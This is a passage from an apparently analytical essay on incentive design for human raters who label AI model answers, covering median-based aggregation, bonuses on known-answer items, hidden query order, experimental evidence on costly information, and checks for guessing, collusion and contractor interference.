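Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, finds a similar limit for merging complete rankings. With four or more alternatives, no rule that treats all voters alike and respects unanimous rankings can stop voters from misreporting their rankings to bring the result closer to their true ones.

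Neither result applies to a majority vote between two answers. A rater who wants A to win can do no better than vote for A, so she has no reason to misreport which answer she wants. But the principal asked which answer is better, and the rule does nothing to make her want the answer she found to be better.

Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption and give up a little strategyproofness to do better than the worst case. Their method estimates each rater's weights and uses the median weight for each feature. Where the data leave the weights uncertain, it scores each candidate model using the least favorable plausible weights. Suppose five raters' weights on warmth are −1, −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1. The average is −0.2, so the model should be less warm. If the last rater exaggerates her weight to 5, the average becomes 0.6 and the model gets warmer, but the median stays at −0.5.

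The added assumption is that the developer can set each feature independently. Otherwise, a rater might concede on one feature to gain on another. Even with this assumption, a small incentive to misreport remains, because estimation errors can give a weight the wrong sign. The most a rater can gain from misreporting is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels she provides, so quadrupling her labels halves it. Her labels also have to cover the whole range of models she might bring about by lying, not just the good ones.

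The bound on lost satisfaction has two parts, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k√(d/n). Adding raters shrinks the first part but enlarges the second. To double the number of raters without enlarging the second part, the developer needs four times as many labels from each rater, or eight times as many in total.

The first part treats the median as a good approximation of the average when there are many raters. This is reasonable if opinions are spread evenly around the middle, but not if a minority feels strongly. If nine raters mildly like a feature (0.1 each) and one finds it unbearable (−5), the average is −0.41 but the median is 0.1. Using the median protects the model from raters who exaggerate their dislike, but it also discounts sincere strong objections.

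The risk may be smaller in practice than these worst cases suggest. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that randomness in raters' choices creates extra room for manipulation, but that this room shrinks exponentially as raters become more decisive about the questions the deployed model will face.

None of these results involves rater effort. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters already know their preferences, and they use no payments. If forming an opinion takes work, the median brings back the problem of the large committee. Whether the median weight is positive or negative depends on which side most raters are on, so a careful rater has as little influence as a liar.

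### What a hidden order does for a rater who steers

Changing the order of queries can't reduce the influence of one motive without also changing the influence of the others. Suppose one rater in the three-rater example always wants A to win, and each win for A on an ordinary item is worth $1 to her. The other two work honestly. The principal also pays a bonus on known-answer items, which make up 5% of the total and which this rater can't recognize.

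Instead of working, she could pick A every time. That would save her $0.50 and change her vote on half the items, namely those where she would otherwise have found B. She stays honest if

0.05 × 0.3 × bonus ≥ $0.50 + 0.95 × ½ × (chance that she is pivotal) × $1.

| How the principal asks | Chance that she is pivotal once asked | Bonus needed per scored item |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.32 | $43 |
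| In turn, position hidden | 0.41 | $46 |
| In turn, she knows she is third | 1.00 | $65 |

A payment of $33.33 is enough for a rater who wants only money. But working and guessing are then equally attractive, so a rater who even slightly wants A to win will pick A every time.

Asking raters in turn gives those who want a right decision, or a prize that only one of them can win, more reason to work. It gives those who want acceptance less reason to work, and it makes steering more rewarding. Hiding raters' positions still helps against steering, because a rater who knows she is third can lie only in the cases her lie will decide. But the main protection has to come from known-answer items, limits on how much one person can label on a topic, or a rule such as the median.

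### Telling the motives apart

The principal can test for the first two motives, acceptance and hiring, by appealing to each one in a random half of the raters. To test for acceptance, she could tell one half that they will later see whether the final decision matched their answer. If that half shifts towards the answers they expect to be popular, they want acceptance. To test for the hiring motive, she could tell a random half that she will choose some of them for a better-paid project. If they shift towards the answer the company seems to favor, that would suggest they are guessing its hunch. She doesn't need to know the right answers for either test, but she does need to give both halves the same kind of questions.

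She can't switch off a wish to steer, but she can look at which way a rater's mistakes go. Suppose she mixes in 40 known-answer items on a topic, and the answer that favors one side of a dispute is right in 20 of them and wrong in the other 20:

| | Right when it favors that side | Right when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Careful rater | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Guesser | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Rater who always backs that side | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

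The last two raters have the same overall score, so a principal who looks only at accuracy would treat a rater who is steering the model as a careless one. She might offer that rater a larger bonus, when it would be better to assign them other topics.

This test can't be used on questions of taste, which have no right answer. A rater who always picks the warmer answer may be exaggerating her preference, or she may like warmth that much, and her labels would look the same either way.

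## Running the scheme and checking that raters work

Suppose a company has 1,000 pairs of model answers to compare and 50 raters who mainly want money. Asking three raters about every pair takes 3,000 queries. Asking a third only when the first two disagree takes about 2,320, and in the three-rater example the decisions are just as accurate. These raters work for bonuses on known-answer items, so asking them in turn mainly saves money, though hiding their positions in the order may also motivate any raters who care about the decision.

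### A batch of 1,000 comparisons

1. The company starts with a pilot made up of known-answer items. Some raters can take as long as they like, while others see each pair just long enough to skim it. The bonus has to pay for the difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the example this is 0.3, but if a skim is right 65% of the time, it is only 0.15 and the bonus has to be twice as large.
2. To estimate what the work costs raters, the company offers them bonuses of different sizes at random and looks for the size beyond which accuracy stops improving. If that happens at $1.70 per right answer, the work costs most raters no more than 0.3 × $1.70, or $0.51.
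3. It announces the rules. Two or three people will judge each pair, and nobody will learn how many came before them. One item in twenty has a known answer and pays $40 if the rater gets it right. Raters will see their results when the batch ends, and the rules won't change before then.
4. For each pair, it draws two raters at random and asks both at the same time. The stopping rule always needs at least two answers, so this saves a round of waiting and doesn't change anyone's reason to work.
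5. If the two disagree, it draws a third rater. The third request looks like any other and shows no posting date.
6. Software applies the stopping rule, and the company pays everyone at the end of the batch.

A bonus of $33.33 would make working and guessing equally attractive. A $40 bonus still makes the work worthwhile for a rater whose cost is $0.60 rather than $0.50. The batch will include about 122 scored answers on top of the 2,320 queries, and the bonuses will total about $3,900. If the company asked three raters about every pair, the bonuses would total about $5,050.

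This saving makes the work take longer. If the company releases 100 pairs a day for ten days, a typical day has 200 opening requests and 32 third requests, and about a third of the pairs take an extra day. Anyone who knows when the batch started can also work out their position on the first day, which has only opening requests, and on the eleventh, which has only third requests. Overlapping each batch with the next one solves this.

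Drawing new raters for every pair prevents fixed teams from forming. In the experiments in *Standing versus Ad Hoc Committees with Costly Information Acquisition* (Seebauer and Großer, 2017), each member of a small committee decided whether to buy a private hint before the committee voted. Standing committees, whose membership was fixed, and ad hoc committees both did poorly on average, but the standing committees did worse and their results varied much more.

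*Individual and Collective Information Acquisition* (Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2022) also provides evidence for leaving the stopping rule to software. In the experiment, participants earned $2 for correctly guessing which of two states was true. They could watch evidence accumulate at 40 cents a minute, and a display showed the current probability of each state. The best policy was to stop at 81% certainty, however long that took. On average, participants stopped at 77%, and they accepted less certainty the longer they had waited. Groups that decided by majority stopped even sooner and were less accurate. Gershkov and Szentes's principal also lowers her standard over time, but she does so to encourage hidden effort. The participants had no such reason, since everyone in a group saw the same evidence and shared its cost.

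Participants who had to choose their viewing time in advance bought 42 seconds on average, when 30 would have been best. Those who could decide as they went along stopped imperfectly but still earned more after costs.

### What people do when information is costly

The effort condition predicts a sharp change, in which everyone works above some threshold and fewer people, or none, work below it. Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2017), in *Voting with endogenous information acquisition*, tested this on 368 students. Each group had to name the color of a jar by majority vote, and everyone in it earned 100 points, worth $1, if the majority was right. Before voting, each member could buy a private hint. All members decided at the same time, and nobody could abstain. When hints were right 70% of the time, the results were:

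| Group size | Price of a hint, in points | Predicted share who buy | Actual share who bought | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 100% | 70% | 78% | 68.5% |
| 3 | 8 | 100% | 58% | 78% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 25 | 0% | 27% | 50% | 56% |
| 7 | 5 | 67% | 77% | 77% | 81.5% |
| 7 | 8 | 0% | 51% | 50% | 71% |
| 13 | 8 | 0% | 46% | 50% | 76% |

People bought too few hints where the theory predicted that everyone would buy, and too many where it predicted that nobody would. At a price of 8 points, larger groups were more accurate, although the theory predicted that they would do no better than a coin flip. The predictions were much closer when hints were always right. In groups of three, 82% of members bought a hint, against a prediction of 83%. In groups of seven, 56% did, against a prediction of 45%.

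According to Bhattacharya and colleagues, the pattern arises because people often, but not always, choose the better option, and because their dislike of risk makes an unreliable hint more attractive than the theory assumes. *Voter motivation and the quality of democratic choice* also finds that voters acquire more information than standard theory predicts, but respond when its cost changes. They gathered more information when they had petitioned for the vote themselves than when the experimenters imposed it.

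The first two rows matter most for a company that sets bonuses. In a group of three where the others buy hints, a hint raises the chance of a right decision by 0.42 × 0.2 = 0.084, which is worth 8.4 points to the buyer. Yet when hints cost 5 points, 30% of members didn't buy one. A company that only just satisfies the effort condition should therefore expect many raters to guess, which is a reason to set the bonus well above the minimum.

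The same rows suggest that hiding positions will have a modest effect. Cutting the price from 8 points to 5 gave members 60% more benefit per point, but the share who bought rose by only 11 percentage points, which could have been chance. In the three-rater example, hiding positions raises the benefit of working by only 29%.

### Experiments on the order of decisions

*Efficiency, Equity, and Timing in Voting Mechanisms* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2005) reports an experiment in which sequential voting did slightly better than simultaneous voting. In groups of three, 69 students each received a free hint that was right 75% of the time, then voted or abstained. Voting cost them 2 or 8 cents, and a right group decision paid each member 40 cents more than a wrong one. In the sequential version, later voters saw the earlier choices.

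| Cost of a vote | Order | Decisions that matched the best use of all three hints | Group's gain over a coin toss, after voting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | Simultaneous | 80% | 26.8 cents |
| 2 cents | Sequential | 85% | 32.6 cents |
| 8 cents | Simultaneous | 73% | 15.7 cents |
| 8 cents | Sequential | 77% | 19.2 cents |

The percentages count a tie as half a match. Of the four differences between sequential and simultaneous voting, only the one in net gain at the 2-cent cost is statistically significant at the 5% level.

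Third voters abstained in 95% of the cases where following their hint could not change the result. But when their vote would have decided the result, they still abstained about a third of the time, even though voting was worth 10 cents to them and cost at most 8 cents. So some people will leave a result to chance even when they know their answer would decide it.

Participants got the hints without doing any work, so this experiment measured their willingness to report rather than to investigate. It also made earlier votes public, so it can't show what hiding them would do.

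Two experiments did hide positions, and their results disagree. Riyanto, Roy and Wong (2025), in *Does position uncertainty foster cooperation?*, ran the eight-player public-goods game described earlier with 288 students and found no gain from hiding positions. Anwar and Georgalos (2024), in *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game*, used groups of four. Riyanto and colleagues report that cooperation in that experiment broke down when players knew their positions and was highest when they didn't and saw only the previous player's choice. But only about a quarter of the players behaved as the theory predicts.

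Riyanto and colleagues attribute the disagreement to group size. If they are right, the result for groups of four is more relevant to a scheme with two or three raters. But in theory, players in both games contribute so that later players will see their contribution and contribute too, and a rater whose answer stays hidden has no such motive.

Riyanto and colleagues asked each player in advance what they would do in every possible situation, so that waiting times wouldn't reveal positions. A company can't do the same with judgements, because raters would have to make every judgement before the company knew whether it needed it.

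None of these experiments tested hidden positions on people judging model answers, so the effect on AI-training raters is still a prediction. The closest evidence on bonuses, the Prolific test by Liu and colleagues, doesn't show how much a bonus increases effort, so a company would learn more from the randomized bonuses in its own pilot.

### Reading the results of a batch

Counting the third answers requires no extra data and can give an early warning of problems. If everyone works and errors are independent, a batch of 1,000 pairs should need 320 third answers on average, and the total will usually fall between 291 and 349.

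| What raters do | Third answers expected |
|---|---|
| All work, with independent errors | 320 |
| All work, with a common finding on 30% of pairs | 224 |
| One in five flips a coin and the rest work | 385 |
| All flip coins | 500 |
| 40% work, 50% pick the longer answer and 10% flip coins | 322 |

The last row assumes that the longer answer is better 60% of the time. Guessing creates disagreements and the shared cue removes them, so total disagreement looks normal even though only 67% of answers are right. The company can't detect this mixture without known-answer items.

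The company should also use only the first two answers on each pair when it calculates how often raters match. Third answers exist only where the first two disagreed, so including them lowers the match rate from 68% to 61% and the resulting estimate of accuracy from 80% to 73%.

Comparing accuracy across positions is equally tricky. Suppose raters are right 95% of the time on half the pairs, which are easy, and 65% of the time on the other half. The first two raters disagree mostly about hard pairs, so 83% of third requests are for hard pairs. Third raters will then be right only 70% of the time, compared with 80% for the first two, even if they all put in the same effort.

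To avoid this, the company should decide at random which known-answer items to send out as third requests, whatever the first two raters said. It can then compare raters' accuracy on items timed like opening requests with their accuracy on items timed like third requests. A difference suggests that raters have found a clue to their position and are changing their effort because of it.

#### A trial that reveals positions

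A more direct test is to tell a random half of the raters their position on every item and keep the other half in the dark. The results also help to show what raters want:

- If they want the bonus for their own right answers, their accuracy shouldn't depend on what they know about their position.
- If they care about the decision, those who know they are third should be more accurate, and those who know they are not should be less so.
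- If they want their answers accepted, those who know they are third should be less accurate, because a third answer always ends up on the winning side.

During the trial, the company should send some pairs to a third rater even when the first two agree, and say so in the rules. Otherwise, on some known-answer items, the message "you are third" would falsely imply that the first two raters had disagreed.

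The trial needs more data than a single batch provides. Suppose the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 0.8 to 0.7, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of scored answers it needs in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and the 80% power. An ordinary batch has only 122 scored answers, or 61 per group, which is enough to detect a fall to about 57% but not a much smaller one. The company would have to run the trial over almost five batches, or raise the share of known-answer items in one batch to 20%.

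The formula treats every answer as independent, but some raters are consistently better than others. If each rater supplies 12 scored answers and two answers from the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, the requirement rises to about 450 per group.

Smaller changes are much harder to detect. Detecting a fall from 0.80 to 0.75 takes about 1,090 scored answers per group. In the jar experiment, the lower price raised the share of people who bought a hint by 11 percentage points. If the share of raters who worked rose by the same amount in the three-rater example, accuracy would rise by about 3 points, and detecting that would take about 2,900 scored answers per group. The company can therefore use the trial to detect a serious loss of effort, but the trial is unlikely to prove that hiding positions helps.

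#### Time and cues

Time spent is useful mainly for catching raters who finish too quickly to have done the work. Nobody can read a thousand words and check a citation in 20 seconds, but a rater who takes ten minutes may have taken a break. If the company rewards long times, raters will leave the window open for longer. It is better to use very short times to decide whose work to inspect.

Third answers should be checked separately, because each one decides a pair. Suppose again that the longer answer is better 60% of the time. If everyone works, about 179 of the 320 third answers should favor the longer one. If a fifth of the third raters pick it without doing the work, the number rises to about 207, which would rarely happen by chance if everyone were working. The 60% is an assumption, and the company would need experts to judge a sample of the disputed pairs to find the real figure.

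### Raters who compare notes

According to Liu and colleagues, annotation now relies on an honor code or cumbersome checks by experts. They quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on the annotation platform Outlier and complained that people there "tried to cheat and scam the system". One anonymous post can't show how common cheating is, but raters can gain from sharing information under the scheme.

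Random assignment leaves small groups of raters little to gain from colluding. With 50 raters, each person judges about 46 ordinary pairs in a batch, and any two people share only one or two of them. A chat group of 20 is more dangerous, because for about half of each member's pairs, at least one other member has judged the same pair.

In each batch, the first two answers will both come from the chat group on about 155 pairs. Honest raters would match on about 105 of these pairs, and raters who copy would match on nearly all of them. The company doesn't know who is in the group, but it can look for unusually high match rates among people who joined through the same referral or work at the same hours.

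Known-answer items can leak in the same way. If the company uses only ten of them for its 122 scored answers, about twelve people will see each one, while no more than three people see an ordinary pair. If four members of a chat group recognize the same item, they know it is scored. The company can prevent this by showing each known-answer item to no more than three people and then retiring it, which requires at least 41 different items per batch.

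One person with several accounts is a special case of the same problem. If both opening requests reach her, the company counts one opinion twice and stops. Random assignment limits the damage here too, because someone who controls five of the 50 accounts will receive both opening requests on only about eight pairs in 1,000. A device or payment address shared by two accounts is a warning sign, although people in the same household may share one innocently. The company can check identities before paying and should give people a chance to explain.

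### Contractors and changes to the rules

Many developers buy labels through another company. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues name Scale AI, Appen and Outlier as examples of data providers. A rater's effort depends on the pay rule that reaches her, which a contractor may change. If the contractor keeps half of the $40 bonus, working adds only 0.05 × 0.3 × $20, or $0.30, to her expected pay. That is less than the $0.50 cost of working, so she will guess, and the developer will pay the full price for her guesses.

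A developer can test whether bonuses reach raters by raising the bonus for a random half of them. If accuracy is well below what the pilot found and the higher bonus doesn't change it, the money may not be reaching them. Asking a few raters what they received is quicker. The developer can also write the bonus into the contract and pay it to raters directly.

The contractor should not know which items have known answers. It wants its workers to score well, so it could send those items to its best workers or correct their responses before delivery, and either would make the batch look better than it is.

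Some contractors add their own reviewers, which turns rating into a job with several stages. In Luo's model, workers at the last stage have the most reason to shirk, so a developer who can inspect only one stage should inspect the final review.

Changing the rules partway through a batch causes trouble even when the change looks minor. After a cut in the time allowed per task, like the one in bianet's account, raters who expect another cut will work as if it had already happened. Signs of this include a sudden drop in the time raters spend on each task, a fall in accuracy that starts on a particular date, and experienced raters leaving. The company should wait until the next batch to make any changes, which also keeps its measurements comparable.

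### Who carries the burden

Asking raters in turn can be unfair to whoever goes first. In the experiment by Battaglini and colleagues, third voters earned about 0.8 cents more per round than first voters when voting cost 2 cents, and about 1.9 cents more when it cost 8. *Efficiency, equity, and timing of voting mechanisms* (Battaglini 2007), the published version of the study, attributes the inequity to early voters bearing more of the costs of participation. Drawing a new order for every pair spreads this burden evenly over time, unlike a fixed order that always starts with the same quick or conscientious person.

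For paid raters, the burden may fall on the third person instead. Everyone gets the same fee per answer, but third requests mostly concern hard pairs, which take longer. Random assignment evens out most of the difference, since each of the 50 raters can expect six or seven third requests over a batch. Paying by the hour, with a sensible limit, would remove the rest and protect a careful rater who spends fifteen minutes on a pair the company expected to take two.

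Raters also need a way to dispute a scored item. If 5% of the recorded answers are wrong, about six of the 122 scored answers in a batch will be checked against a wrong answer, and careful raters will usually lose $40 on each. An expert can review their objections after the batch ends, and the company can correct its records when an objection succeeds. Because the company retires scored items after a few uses, discussing them openly reveals little that raters could use later.
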